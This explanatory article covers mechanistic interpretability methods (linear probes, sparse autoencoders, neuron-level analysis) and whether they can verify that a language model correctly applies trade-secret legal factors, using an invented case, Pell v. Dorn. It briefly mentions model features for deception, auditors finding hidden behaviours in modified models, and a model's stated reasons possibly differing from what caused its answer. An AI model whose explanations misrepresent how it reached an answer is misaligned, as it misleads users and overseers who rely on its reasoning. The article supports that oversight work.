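# Mechanistic Interpretability of Concepts in Language Models and the Verification of Legal and Moral Reasoning

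## Concepts, reasons and the inside of a language model

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside a trained machine-learning model. Researchers try to explain a model's output by finding the internal parts and steps that produced it. Much of their work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some researchers study how these models represent concepts, for example whether anything inside a model corresponds to bribery or to a broken promise.

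The question matters because people ask language models who should win a dispute, or whether an act is wrong, and usually get an answer with reasons. A lawyer who wants to rely on such an answer has to know whether it is correct and whether those reasons influenced it. Law is a convenient place to study this because, for some kinds of dispute, legal experts have written down which facts should count and which party each fact helps, while few moral questions have a comparable list.

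### From a prompt to the next word

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, often with more than a hundred thousand entries. The prompt "The recipe was kept" becomes four tokens, one per word. For each token, the model looks up a vector, which is a list of numbers, typically a few thousand long. These four vectors are the starting state of the residual stream, which has one vector per token position. Every later part of the model reads from the stream and adds to it.

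The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Qwen3-8B, an open model that is small by current standards, has 36. Each layer has an attention step and a neuron step.

Attention moves information between positions. At the position of "kept", it computes a weight for that token and each earlier one, and the weights add up to one. It then adds a blend of information from all four positions, in proportion to their weights, to the vector at "kept". Several "attention heads" each add their own blend at the same time. If "recipe" has a high weight, the vector at "kept" will then carry information about recipes.

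The neuron step works on each position separately. In the simplest design a neuron forms a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector, gives an output near zero unless the sum is large enough, and adds its own fixed pattern of numbers to the vector in proportion to that output. With *h* for the vector at one position, and leaving out some rescaling, a layer comes to this:

*h* ← *h* + attention(*h* and the earlier vectors)

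*h* ← *h* + neurons(*h*)

Since both steps add to the stream, layer 30 can still use something that layer 5 contributed. After the last layer, the model scores every vocabulary entry against the vector at the final position and turns the scores into probabilities. "Secret" might get 40 per cent and "in" 15 per cent, as in "kept in a safe". The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the computation again to get the next token.

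Training sets the model's weights, which stay the same for every prompt. Activations are the numbers the model computes while it processes a particular text, including the residual vectors and the neuron outputs. A researcher with access to the model can record every activation, but the numbers have no labels, and a single number can mix several kinds of information. When someone asks whether a plaintiff should win a lawsuit, the model computes a probability for "yes", but nothing in the recorded activations marks which facts of the case affected that probability.

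### Concepts and words

A concept, as used here, is a distinction that sorts cases regardless of how they are worded. Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, use short invented stories about companies that failed to protect their information. In one, the company leaves its specifications on a shared drive with no access controls. In another, the plaintiff "took no steps to limit which employees could view the process". Both stories express the same concept in quite different words. Nearly identical sentences can also state facts that a court would treat as different, such as "Dorn could have reverse engineered the valve" and "Dorn reverse engineered the valve".

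Legal concepts can also group things that look nothing alike. Bench-Capon's *HYPO's Legacy* describes a line of cases in which a scaffold, an elevator, a bottle of aerated water and a coffee urn all counted as relevantly similar to an automobile, because each was dangerous but not visibly so.

Researchers disagree about whether a system trained only to predict the next token has concepts at all. On the deflationary view, it only matches patterns of words from its training text. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, reply that the training task reveals little about how a model performs it. Text describes the same thing in many ways, and a model predicts such text better if it forms a single internal state that unites the descriptions. This state should respond to the thing under all its descriptions and reach its highest values only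 for that thing. Beckmann and Queloz accept, however, that cruder mechanisms survive alongside the more sophisticated ones. A model might therefore apply a legal concept to one question and rely on a familiar phrase for the next.

### Pell v. Dorn

Suppose that Pell, a manufacturer, sells a valve and guards the drawings that give its internal dimensions. Anyone can buy the valve, and a competent engineer could take it apart and work out the dimensions in a few weeks, which is called reverse engineering. Dorn, a competitor, instead pays one of Pell's engineers to change jobs and bring the dimensions along. Pell sues for misappropriation of a trade secret, and Dorn answers that it could have obtained the same information lawfully.

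Part of the law consists of rules, which attach a consequence to a condition. Under the U.S. Code (2021), the "improper means" of acquiring a secret include theft and bribery but not reverse engineering. This rule concerns what Dorn did, which was to bribe someone. The Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual 1136 Defenses* accordingly advises that a defendant cannot defeat a prosecution by claiming that the secret "could have been discovered by reverse engineering". It relies on *Telerate v. Caro* (1988), in which a federal court in New York held that the inquiry should focus on improper means, not on whether someone could deduce the secret.

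Dorn's point is still relevant, because Pell's case depends on having had a trade secret. The easier it is to obtain information properly, the weaker the claim that it was secret. But the same fact should not excuse how Dorn actually obtained the information. Lawyers also find this distinction hard. Graves (2025), a practising lawyer, argues that courts confuse the ready availability of information with reverse engineering.

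Rules leave open how much the fact should count, so courts turn to precedents, earlier decisions on similar facts that they are obliged to follow. In *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery* (1987), the Alabama Court of Civil Appeals dealt with a bar owner's recipe for Lynchburg Lemonade, a drink made of whiskey, Triple Sec, sweet and sour mix and 7-Up. The owner, Tony Mason, had told the recipe only to his bartenders and instructed them to keep it to themselves, and they mixed the drink out of the customers' sight. A sales representative of the distillery learned the recipe at the bar, and about a year later the distillery was developing a national promotion for the drink. At least one witness testified that he could duplicate the drink after tasting it. The judges called this kind of testimony a strong factor against Mason, but held that it had to be weighed with everything else and could not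 defeat his claim on its own.

In Alabama at the time, a "scintilla" of evidence was enough to take a case to the jury, so the judges decided only that a jury could find for Mason. The jury had found for him and awarded him one dollar.

### Legal factors

Researchers in AI and law, a field that builds computer models of legal argument, have developed a notation for comparisons of this kind. *Modelling Legal Argument* (Ashley, 1988) describes HYPO, a program that generates arguments for both sides of a trade-secret dispute from past and hypothetical cases. HYPO compared its 33 cases along 13 dimensions, most of them scales running from the best position for one party to the best position for the other. Vincent Aleven developed its successor, CATO, with Ashley to teach law students how to distinguish cases. CATO covered 148 cases and replaced the dimensions with 26 factors.

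A factor is a typical fact pattern that is either present in a case or absent, and always favours the same side. This makes cases easy to compare. But as Bench-Capon points out in his history of HYPO, the analyst who codes the case decides, for example, how good precautions must be to count as security measures, and the parties can no longer argue about it.

Three factors are present in *Pell v. Dorn*: F2 (the defendant paid the plaintiff's employee to switch sides), F6 (the plaintiff adopted security measures) and F16 (the information could be learned by reverse engineering). F25, which applies when the defendant actually reverse engineered the information, is absent. The table takes its coding of *Mason* from Bench-Capon's *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021). He warns that the coding is his own and is only for illustration.

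| Factor | Favours | *Pell v. Dorn* | *Mason* |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 Disclosure in negotiations | Defendant | No | Yes |
| F2 Bribed employee | Plaintiff | Yes | No |
| F6 Security measures | Plaintiff | Yes | Yes |
| F15 Unique product | Plaintiff | No | Yes |
| F16 Could be reverse engineered | Defendant | Yes | Yes |
| F21 Defendant knew it was confidential | Plaintiff | No | Yes |
| F25 Was reverse engineered | Defendant | No | No |

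Pell will cite *Mason*, and Dorn will try to distinguish it. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact test for distinctions. A factor is a distinction if it favours the side that won the precedent and appears only in the precedent, or if it favours the side that lost and appears only in the new case. By this test Dorn has two distinctions, F15 (the product was unique) and F21 (the defendant knew the information was confidential). Pell can answer both. Dorn bribed an engineer and so almost certainly knew the information was confidential, which means a fuller coding of the new case would include F21. On F15, Bench-Capon notes that the judges in *Mason* did not mention the uniqueness of the drink when they explained why easy duplication did not defeat the claim.

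If a person or model reading the case mistakes F16 for F25, Dorn gains a third distinction, because F25 favours the defendant and does not appear in *Mason*. Wyner and Bench-Capon's *Argument Schemes for Legal Case-based Reasoning* includes a variation on *Mason* in which the defendant both bribed an employee and reverse engineered the product. In their scheme, both facts bear on whether the defendant used questionable means, and the reverse engineering can cancel the bribe. The mistake would therefore also let Dorn answer the bribery with reverse engineering it never did.

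CATO itself combines two questions that the court in *Telerate* kept separate. One of the broader concerns it places above the factors is, in the wording of Zhang and colleagues, that the defendant obtained the information legitimately "or could have done so". *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning* (2022) lists F16 among the factors that bear on whether the information was valuable, which is closer to how the judges in *Mason* treated it. A written standard is a great help for checking a model, but it is the work of particular experts, who do not agree on everything.

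### Causes and justifications

"Pell will probably win" is a forecast, and someone could make it from the judge's past record without looking at the facts. "Pell ought to win" is a normative judgment about what someone should decide, and it can be wrong by a standard that does not depend on the person judging. Beckmann and Queloz make a similar point about concepts in general when they say there must be a difference between applying a concept correctly and only thinking that one has.

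In law, the standard comes from rules and precedents, and ultimately from the purposes they serve. A commentary available from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, gives two main purposes for trade-secret law. Early courts stressed that gaining an advantage through a breach of confidence is unfair, and later justifications added the aim of encouraging investment in research. Given the first purpose, "could have" does not excuse Dorn, because the breach of confidence still happened. Moral judgments are normative in the same sense, but people disagree far more about the standard.

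The justification for a judgment can differ from its cause. A judge might rule for Pell out of dislike for Dorn's owner and then write a faultless opinion about bribery. The opinion justifies the ruling, but the dislike caused it. The difference would show if the next case involved no bribery and the judge ruled against Dorn again. With a language model, the justification is the text it generates and the cause is the computation that led to the answer. Whether they match has to be tested by experiment, because the text will read equally well either way.

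A causal account of a model's answer also does not justify that answer. A complete record of every multiplication that produced the word "yes" would explain why the model gave that answer, but it would not show whether Pell ought to win.

### Present, used, rightly used

Someone who says they have found a legal concept in a model may be making any of three claims, each stronger than the one before. F16 shows how a weaker claim can be true when a stronger one is false.

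F16 is *present* if an observer can tell from the model's activations whether a text describes information open to reverse engineering. Zhang and Ashley, who looked for all 26 CATO factors inside three small models, point out that a model may link a passage with reverse engineering because it detects that inspection would reveal the information, because the wording is familiar, or because of the commercial setting. A signal based on wording will work well on familiar phrasing but fail when someone describes the same fact differently.

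The claim that F16 is *used* means that the model's answer depends on it. F16 can be present without being used. Suppose the signal for F16 is there while the model processes *Pell v. Dorn*, and the model answers "Pell". A researcher removes the signal, and neither the answer nor its probability changes, because the bribe had already settled the matter. The model then did not use F16. Beckmann and Queloz report a similar requirement from recent philosophy, that an internal state represents something only if it plays a causal part in the model's behaviour towards that thing, and does so in a way that explains the model's success. Even if a simple classifier fails to find F16, the model may still use the information in a form that the classifier cannot detect.

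F16 is *rightly used* when the answer depends on it in the way the law requires, so dependence alone is not enough. A model might find for Dorn because Dorn could have taken the valve apart, which treats F16 as if it were F25. Or it might conclude that a valve anyone can take apart holds no secret, where *Mason* calls for weighing. In either case, removing F16 will change the answer even though the model has the law wrong. Even a correct verdict is weak evidence that F16 is rightly used, since a model could find for Pell while counting F16 in Pell's favour.

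To tell these apart, we have to change the facts of the case one at a time. If Dorn had bought a valve and measured it instead of bribing someone, the answer should change to Dorn. If taking the valve apart would destroy what there was to measure, Pell's claim to a secret should become stronger, and the bribe should count as much as before.

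## Directions, features and neurons as carriers of concepts

To find out whether F16 is present in a model, a researcher has to know where to look. The model computes thousands of numbers, called activations, per token at every layer. The fact that anyone could take Pell's valve apart might correspond to one of those numbers, to a pattern across many of them, or to neither. Most researchers have worked on the assumption that concepts are patterns, specifically directions in the space of activations. The older idea that single neurons stand for concepts had few defenders for several years but returned in late 2026.

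### Concepts as directions

A residual vector of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A direction in this space is a fixed pattern of change, such as the first number rising by four units for every unit the second falls. According to the linear representation hypothesis, models represent concepts as directions, so the more a text has to do with secrecy, the further its activation lies along the direction for secrecy. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) credits the hypothesis's current wording to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) and counts 447 new papers that used the term in 2025, up from 11 in 2023.

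The simplest way to find a direction is to subtract one average activation from another. In a toy example, a model has only three numbers per vector and processes four short texts. In two of the texts, a company guards its information, and the activations are (4, 1, 2) and (6, 1, 0), which average to (5, 1, 1). In the other two, the company leaves its information unprotected, and the activations are (1, 1, 2) and (1, 3, 0), which average to (1, 2, 1). The direction is the first average minus the second, (4, −1, 0).

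Researchers score a new text by multiplying its activation by the direction, number by number, and adding up the products. A text with activation (4, 2, 5) scores 16 − 2 + 0 = 14. The point halfway between the two averages, (3, 1.5, 1), scores 10.5, so the new text falls on the careful side. The text's third number doesn't affect its score because the direction's third number is 0. A classifier that uses a weighted sum like this to detect a concept in activations is called a linear probe. Researchers can also add the direction to an activation to see whether the model's behaviour changes, which they call steering.

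The subtraction captures every difference between the two groups of texts. If the careful companies were all software firms, the direction would partly represent software.

Early evidence for such directions came in 2013, when Mikolov and colleagues found that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". The pattern holds for only some analogies. Arithmetic with GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, gave the right answer for 75 per cent of the analogies in one test of this kind and under 30 per cent in a larger one.

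Linear probes can be inaccurate when they are trained to detect a different concept from the one a model uses. In a small model trained on records of the board game Othello, probes that classified pieces as black or white were right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time. Accuracy rose to 99 per cent when researchers trained probes to distinguish "my" pieces from "your" pieces instead. Similarly, a probe for "facts that help the plaintiff" might do badly on a model that sorts facts by whether they help the party asking the question.

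Lee and colleagues describe a stricter version of the hypothesis, which Park and colleagues proposed in 2024. It starts from pairs that differ in one respect, such as "king" and "queen", and requires that a single direction both measures the difference and produces it when added to the activation. Park and colleagues proved that one direction can meet both requirements if angles are measured in a suitable way. The proof covers only the last layer, immediately before the model scores possible next words. If a model weighs a bribe against reverse engineering at all, it presumably does so in earlier layers.

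### Concepts that are not single directions

The strong form of the linear hypothesis, that models represent every concept as a direction, is false. The standard counterexample is days of the week, which researchers found arranged in a two-dimensional circle in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, two older models. Position along a single direction cannot distinguish all the points on a circle, just as the horizontal position of a clock's hour hand cannot distinguish one o'clock from five. Other researchers found that models represent the numbers in addition problems along a spiral. *belief manifolds and how to steer along them* describes a "geometric turn" in the field towards curved shapes like these, and presents it as a generalisation of the linear hypothesis.

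Researchers have found no direction for some relations. Merullo and colleagues found a linear relation between countries and their capitals in the models GPT-J and OLMo 7B, but none between companies and their chief executives, which occur together much less often in text. Misappropriation by bribery is not a common topic either, and the survey's list of experiments includes no legal concepts.

The weak form is only the claim that some concepts are directions. Lee and colleagues object that this is almost impossible to refute and gives no assurance about other concepts or models. They want each claim to name the model, the layer, the definition of the concept and the test data. By that standard, "models represent secrecy linearly" would have to be narrowed to something like "a linear probe separates these 200 stories at layer 20 of Qwen3-8B".

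### More concepts than dimensions

If two directions are at right angles, a reading along one is unaffected by the other. But a space of 4,096 dimensions has only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, and a model that can discuss law, chemistry and football presumably needs many more concepts than that.

Superposition is the hypothesis that models represent more concepts than they have dimensions by using directions that are only nearly at right angles. A space with many dimensions has room for far more of these than directions exactly at right angles. The usual measure of overlap is the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 0 at a right angle and 1 if they coincide. For two random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the typical overlap is about 1/64, or 0.016.

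The drawback is interference, which means that a concept that is present makes other concepts look slightly present too. The effect is easiest to see in a plane, which has far too little room for five concepts. Suppose the directions for concepts A to E point to the corners of a regular pentagon. If only A is present, at strength 1, the readings are 1 for A, 0.31 for its neighbours B and E, and −0.81 for C and D. A neuron can remove this interference by subtracting 0.31 from each reading and setting negative results to zero, which leaves only A, at 0.69. If A and C are both present at strength 1, they largely cancel each other out and read 0.19 each, while B, which lies between them and is absent, reads 0.62. The same subtraction then removes A and C and leaves only B.

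Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was usually absent, two features rarely appeared together and interfered, and the network stored extra features in overlapping directions. Networks without the step that sets negative values to zero never did this. The data were artificial, and they thought it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

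Overlap between two features does no harm if their concepts never occur together. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) therefore measures interference as the product of how much two features overlap, how often they are active together, and how strong they are when that happens. By this measure, features for trade secrets and the offside rule could overlap with almost no interference. But F16 and F25 would often be active together, because texts that say someone reverse engineered a product usually also imply that it was possible. An overlap between them would blur the distinction that *Pell v. Dorn* depends on.

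How many features can a layer store in this way? Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, proved upper and lower bounds. Let *m* be the number of features in total and *k* the largest number present at once. They assume that an activation is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature, and they ask how many neurons *d* the layer needs if a weighted sum is to recover every feature with only a small error. A number proportional to

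*k*² log *m*

is enough, and the layer cannot manage with much less: the lower bound is proportional to (*k*² / log *k*) log(*m*/*k*).

The number of neurons a layer needs grows with the logarithm of the number of features it stores, so, leaving constants aside, a trillion features take only about twice as many neurons as a million. It also grows with the square of the number of features present at once, so doubling that number takes roughly four times as many neurons. More elaborate decoding would avoid the square, since classical results put the requirement at *k* log(*m*/*k*), but the next layer of a model and a linear probe both start with weighted sums. A model that has read a long case file may well need many concepts at a single position, which is when reading them with weighted sums becomes unreliable.

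The same work distinguishes the direction a model writes from the direction an observer should read, which researchers often confuse. Suppose that bribery adds (1, 0) to an activation and secrecy adds (0.6, 0.8). These vectors overlap heavily, but a probe with weights (1, −0.75) gives 1 for bribery and 0 for secrecy. A probe can therefore work perfectly without matching the vector that the model adds for the concept.

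### Sparse autoencoders

A difference of averages finds only concepts that the researcher thought of beforehand. If a model does store thousands of features on top of one another, researchers would like to separate them without a list. The sparse autoencoder is the best-known tool for this. It is a second, much simpler network that researchers train on recorded activations while the language model itself stays unchanged. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used this version, where *x* is an activation:

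Encoder: *f* = ReLU(*W*(*x* − *c*) + *b*)

Decoder: *x̂* = *c* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Loss: |*x* − *x̂*|² + *λ*(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

The encoder computes a weighted sum for each feature, and ReLU sets negative results to zero. The decoder approximates the activation by multiplying each feature's direction *d* by the feature's value, adding up the results, and adding a constant offset vector *c*. The loss is the squared error of this reconstruction plus a penalty on the total of the feature values. Training adjusts the weights and directions to make the loss small, and the penalty causes most features to be zero for any given activation.

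In a small example, each activation has two numbers, there are three features, and *c* is zero. Researchers have labelled each feature according to the texts that activate it. Given a text about a secret recipe, the model produces the activation (3, 5).

| Feature | Direction | Encoder's sum | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes | (1, 0) | 3 − 5 = −2 | 0 |
| Secrecy | (0, 1) | −3 + 5 − 2 = 0 | 0 |
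| Secret recipes | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.8 + 4 = 5.8 | 5.8 |

The decoder returns 5.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.48, 4.64), with a squared error of 0.36. If *λ* is 0.2, the penalty is 1.16 and the loss is 1.52. The autoencoder could instead have represented the text as 3 parts recipes and 5 parts secrecy. That reconstruction is perfect, but the penalty on a total of 8 is 1.60, so the single feature has the lower loss. If *λ* is 0.1, the pair has the lower loss, at 0.80 compared with 0.94 for the single feature. Whether a text about a secret recipe activates the secrecy feature therefore depends on the researcher's choice of *λ*.

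Bricken and colleagues tried the method on a language model with a single layer and 512 neurons. One of its neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The team trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion activations, and the features were much easier to describe than the neurons. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic applied the method to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. They found features for the Golden Gate Bridge, deception and security flaws in code. When they increased the activation of the bridge feature, the model wrote more about the bridge.

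The collections have since grown to hundreds of thousands or millions of features. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, observe that the main difficulty is now finding the interesting ones. They took 36,864 features from a small model and had another language model label each one from the 16 passages that activated it most. Large groups of these features concerned punctuation, menu symbols and keyboard shortcuts. Because each label is a guess from a few extreme examples, a feature labelled "bribery" might respond to any payment to an employee.

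### What goes wrong with sparse features

Autoencoders lose a good deal when they reconstruct a model's activations. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (Bushnaq, 2024) estimates the effect of replacing the activations at one layer with an autoencoder's reconstruction. With the best autoencoders of the time, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. What the autoencoder left out evidently mattered for the model's predictions, and it could include some legal concepts.

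The features also depend on the training run. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activations from the model Llama 3 8B, varying only the random starting weights. Of 131,000 features, only about 30 per cent appeared in both runs. A reported feature for reverse engineering might therefore not appear in a second run.

Features also change with the size of the autoencoder. In feature splitting, a broad feature for secrecy may disappear in a larger autoencoder and leave narrower features for passwords, locked rooms and confidentiality agreements. In feature absorption, the broad feature survives but fails to activate on some of its cases because narrower features take them over. This happens in the worked example above, where the secrecy feature is zero at the higher penalty even though the text is about a secret. A lawyer who relied on that feature would wrongly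 conclude that the model had not detected the secret.

Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested whether active features behave like a list of the concepts in a text. If they did, putting "yellow" before "shovel" should add features at the word "shovel" and remove none, because a yellow shovel is still a shovel. But in 200 series of phrases with up to five adjectives before a noun, features that were active for the bare noun became inactive when adjectives were added. The overlap between sets of active features was also essentially uncorrelated with human judgments of typicality, such as how typical a robin or a penguin is as a bird. For sorting words into human categories, the feature sets did slightly worse than the raw activations. The main results come from a very small model, Gemma 3 270M, though the paper reports similar patterns in others.

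An intelligible feature also doesn't prove that the model has learned anything. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and, using a then-standard analysis, found brain regions that predicted emotional scenes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns of the same problem in AI interpretability, where sparse autoencoders, probes and some causal methods can all produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

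In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results for sparse autoencoders on a practical task, recognising harmful requests. Ordinary linear probes on the activations did better than probes restricted to sparse-autoencoder features, especially on kinds of request missing from the training examples. Because the features were supposed to be closer to the model's real concepts, probes using them should have done better on unfamiliar requests. The team then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

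### The case for keeping them

In the defenders' most developed reply, *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) offer a theory of why features vary. They assume that a model's activations are sums of a fixed set of features. They prove that an autoencoder too small to hold the whole set will, under certain conditions, recover the most common features in its training data first and add rarer ones as it grows. Autoencoders trained on different data would then recover different but overlapping sets of features, and a broad feature that had split into narrower ones should reappear once the autoencoder is large enough to hold them all.

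The tests used autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features. About 70 per cent of the features found at a size of roughly 4,000 had a match at every larger size. Autoencoders trained on different kinds of text shared 26 to 59 per cent of their features. For principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions in which data vary most, the overlap was mostly 0 and at most 15 per cent. In hierarchies such as places and biological species, some broad features did disappear and then return.

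This is good evidence that the features are not just accidents of training. But both models tested are embedding models, which turn a text into one vector for purposes such as search and do not write answers. A feature can also be stable without the model using it.

The poor results on harmful requests have a simpler explanation. A probe is the obvious tool when someone already knows which concept to look for and has labelled examples, whereas a sparse autoencoder can find concepts nobody had listed. *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers use autoencoders this way, to find out what was active in conversations where a model behaved worryingly. They also complain that even a short conversation yields thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them "boring".

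One variant averages the residual vectors over a whole turn of conversation before training the autoencoder. In one example, a model was asked for the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it and answered 95. The strongest ordinary features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest averaged feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. Another model, acting as judge, preferred the averaged features as a description of a turn 77 per cent of the time. When it had to pick the right turn out of ten, it succeeded 74 per cent of the time with the averaged features and 95 per cent with the ordinary ones, because ordinary features often contain the exact wording. The averaged features could be more useful for legal texts, since a factor such as "the plaintiff took security measures" is seldom a property of any one word.

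### The return to neurons

Researchers turned to autoencoders because individual neurons looked impossible to interpret. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons that respond to unrelated things are called polysemantic. The leading explanation for them was superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons, so several features have to share a neuron.

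Polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition, however. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists several ways. In the simplest, two neurons represent two features as directions at right angles, but the first feature raises both neurons' activations, while the second raises one and lowers the other. Each neuron then responds to both features, although there are as many neurons as features. In another case, from Bricken and colleagues, a single neuron is either on or off, and four equally common situations, A to D, are each followed by a different word. The average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron responds only to A and about 0.7 if it responds to both A and B, so training favours a neuron that responds to both.

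Early in 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues showed in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as sparse-autoencoder features, and used neurons to trace how a model arrives at an output. In October, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued more broadly in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread its founding examples, including one he had helped discover. In 2019, he and Chris Olah had found an image model in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, and they took this for superposition. He now thinks it was ordinary composition, because nothing later in the network reads that combination back out.

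On his account, most apparent mixtures arise when a neuron extends its original job through related steps. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The first and last of these look unrelated unless one has seen the step between them. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron "poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron's output) have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. He warns that these numbers depend on where one sets the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one job. For law, the second choice matters more, because a neuron for "reverse engineering" would count as having one job even if it covered both F16 and F25.

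Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), also at Goodfire, followed in November with experiments on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, reported in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. This mixture-of-experts model uses only some groups of neurons, the "experts", for each token. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of expert-neuron activations at each step, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. They then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write a short description of each. Given the description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. It could also simulate strong activations well enough to repair 73 per cent of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.

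Random text is an easy comparison, because the description "bribery" would pass the test even if the neuron also responded to lawful recruitment. The simulation is stronger evidence because it checks whether the description captures the part of the neuron's activity that the rest of the model depends on. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examine both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases, though the inputs seem unrelated. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

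Because of the words "at once", a neuron could contribute one concept on one input and an unrelated concept on another and still pass the test. The John neuron also shows that reading a neuron's outputs can miss what activated it. A neuron that added "plaintiff" whenever the facts favoured the plaintiff would be perfectly readable, but its output would be the same whether the bribe or the security measures had activated it, so the output would not reveal the reason for the legal decision.

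The two camps may disagree less than their titles suggest. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. She argues that interference everywhere would create too much noise, and that compression is much more necessary in the stream. This is plausible, since the neurons of every layer write into the same stream. If she is right, researchers can study neurons directly but will still need something like an autoencoder for the vectors that pass between layers.

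Even a full set of readable neurons might not explain very much. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai took the 2.9 per cent rise in loss as a fixed limit and measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to stay within it. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number per token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has so many more neurons. In the model that Goodfire tested, the share kept is about 18 per cent, not 8, when the count includes the always-on neurons that Goodfire left alone.

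Shone and Dunlap find much the same with single facts. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of them relate to that fact. In the practical tests in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons were also about as good as trained methods for steering, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in modified models.

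In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous testingthewaters (2026) calls Goodfire's work interesting and well thought through, but judges it by the field's original hope of explaining, and even predicting, the new and sometimes harmful things models do in unexpected situations. Average loss over a large body of text gives little information about behaviour that only an unusual prompt brings out.

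A legal verdict raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Suppose every neuron active when a model answers "Pell" had an accurate label. The labels might include bribery, valves, confidentiality and reverse engineering, among many thousands of others. They would not show whether the model treated reverse engineering as weakening Pell's claim to a secret or as excusing the bribe, because that depends on how the neurons affected one another and the answer.

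## Reading legal and moral concepts from a model's activations

A lawyer checking *Pell v. Dorn* knows which concept to look for, because CATO defines F16 to mean that the information could be learned by reverse engineering. The lawyer needs to know whether a model's activations differ between texts where this is true and texts where it isn't. Researchers usually test this with a linear probe, which can show that a concept is present in the activations but not that the model uses it.

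### How a linear probe works

A linear probe turns an activation *h* into a probability that the concept applies:

*p* = σ(*w*₁(*h*₁ − *μ*₁) + *w*₂(*h*₂ − *μ*₂) + …)

σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Here *μ* is the average activation over the training texts, and *w* holds one weight for each number in the activation. The function σ converts the weighted sum into a probability, so a sum of 0 gives 0.5, a sum of 2 gives about 0.88 and a sum of −2 gives about 0.12. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) uses this version. Training leaves the language model unchanged. It adjusts the weights in small steps to make the known labels of the training texts more probable, and a penalty discourages large weights.

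The researcher also has to choose a layer and reduce each text to one vector. Poulis and colleagues take the vector at the last token, where attention can gather information from the whole text. Others average the vectors for all the tokens.

A probe with 4,096 weights can fit almost any labelling of a few hundred texts, even a random one, so its success on its training texts means very little. Researchers therefore score the probe on texts they held back from training.

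The usual metric is the AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive text above a random negative one. Suppose three texts with F16 score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and four texts without it score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The text with F16 scores higher in 11 of the 12 possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUC is 11/12, or 0.92. Random guessing gives 0.5. An AUC near 0 means the probe separates the two groups but ranks them backwards.

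### What to compare the score with

If every positive text contains the phrase "reverse engineer" and no negative text does, a probe can get a perfect score by detecting the phrase, which a text search could also do. Researchers check for this by training a second classifier on the words alone. This classifier commonly uses TF-IDF, which counts the words in each text and gives more weight to words that are rare in the collection.

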